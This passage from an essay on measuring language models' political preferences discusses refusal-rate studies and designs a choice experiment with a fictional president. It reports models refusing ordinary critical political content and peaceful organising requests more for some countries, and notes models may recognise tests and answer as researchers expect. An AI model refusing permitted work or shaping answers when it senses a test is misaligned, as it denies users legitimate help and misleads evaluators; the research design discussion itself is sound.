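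A refusal to help is equally poor evidence that a model approves of a government. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that models refused 34 per cent of requests for critical political material, such as flyers and poems, about countries with restrictive governments, compared with 14 per cent for permissive ones. The difference could reflect sympathy with restrictive governments, or training to avoid content that might get the user arrested.

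The method of gaining power matters most for a regime preference, but *PowerBench* deliberately leaves it out. Researchers could combine its approach with a choice experiment. A fictional president would ask the model for help in staying in office by one of three methods, chosen at random: campaigning harder, postponing the election or replacing the judges. The scenario would also vary whether the economy was growing or shrinking. If the model helped postpone an election when the economy was growing but refused when it was shrinking, that would show that it gives up elections for economic growth.

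Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, show that this kind of experiment is practical. They gave ten models requests that were identical except for one political feature. Chinese models refused much more often when a request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional place. They also refused more often when a request would help people organise collectively, even if the activity was peaceful and supported the government. Concern about any independent mobilisation would explain this, whereas a simple preference for the government would not. Overall refusal rates could not have distinguished between these explanations.

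### Objections to choice experiments on models

Making a model choose may create a preference that wasn't there. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer direct questions about their preferences with "equal preference" or "depends", and they gave one of these answers between 48 and 100 per cent of the time. If a model with no preference chose at random, its measured effects would be near zero, which would not mislead researchers. But a nearly indifferent model might always break ties in favour of elections and so look strongly committed to them. Researchers could detect this by varying the growth rate from, say, 1 to 10 per cent. A model with a strong preference would keep choosing elections even if that meant much lower growth, but a small difference in growth would be enough to change the choice of a model that was only breaking ties.

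Adding a neutral option helps only partly. In tests of social bias, *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that when models had a neutral option but still committed to an answer, their choices closely resembled those they made without the option. That suggests forced choices are not always artificial. But models don't always use a neutral option when they should. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave four models problems for which "none of the above" was correct. Three chose it 56 to 61 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it 3 per cent. Researchers should therefore run the experiment with and without a neutral option and report how often each model uses it.

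Models may also recognise a test and give the answers they associate with a researcher. Graham and Svolik reduced the same risk with people by hiding the undemocratic item among ordinary facts about a candidate. A list of only elections, courts and press freedom is much easier to recognise as a test. Researchers could work the attributes into an ordinary task, such as advising a charity on where to open an office, and show each version in a separate conversation, though a model might still guess the purpose. The choice between "A" and "B" is also a closed question, and results from closed questions did not predict models' writing in *AuAu*. Researchers would therefore need to compare the results with how models handle realistic requests.

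The list of attributes depends on a theory of democracy, and this problem is harder to avoid. Adsera and colleagues included only free elections because they used a thin definition of democracy. Graham and Svolik, following Dahl, also included civil liberties and checks on the executive. Respondents have their own theories too. In Poland, *The Demand Side of Democratic Backsliding* found that voters with a more liberal understanding of democracy were more likely to punish candidates who violated liberal principles, even candidates from their own party.

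The wording of each attribute also matters. "Prosperity" and "hardship" differ more vividly than "limits on the executive" and "no limits", which may be one reason the economy had the larger effect in Neundorf and colleagues' experiment. Readers of a choice experiment can at least see these decisions, and those who reject the theory can still use the separate effects. But the experiment can't measure the effect of an attribute that the researchers left out. If no country in the experiment chose its officials by lot or had a single ruling party, the results couldn't show whether a model would prefer either to elections.
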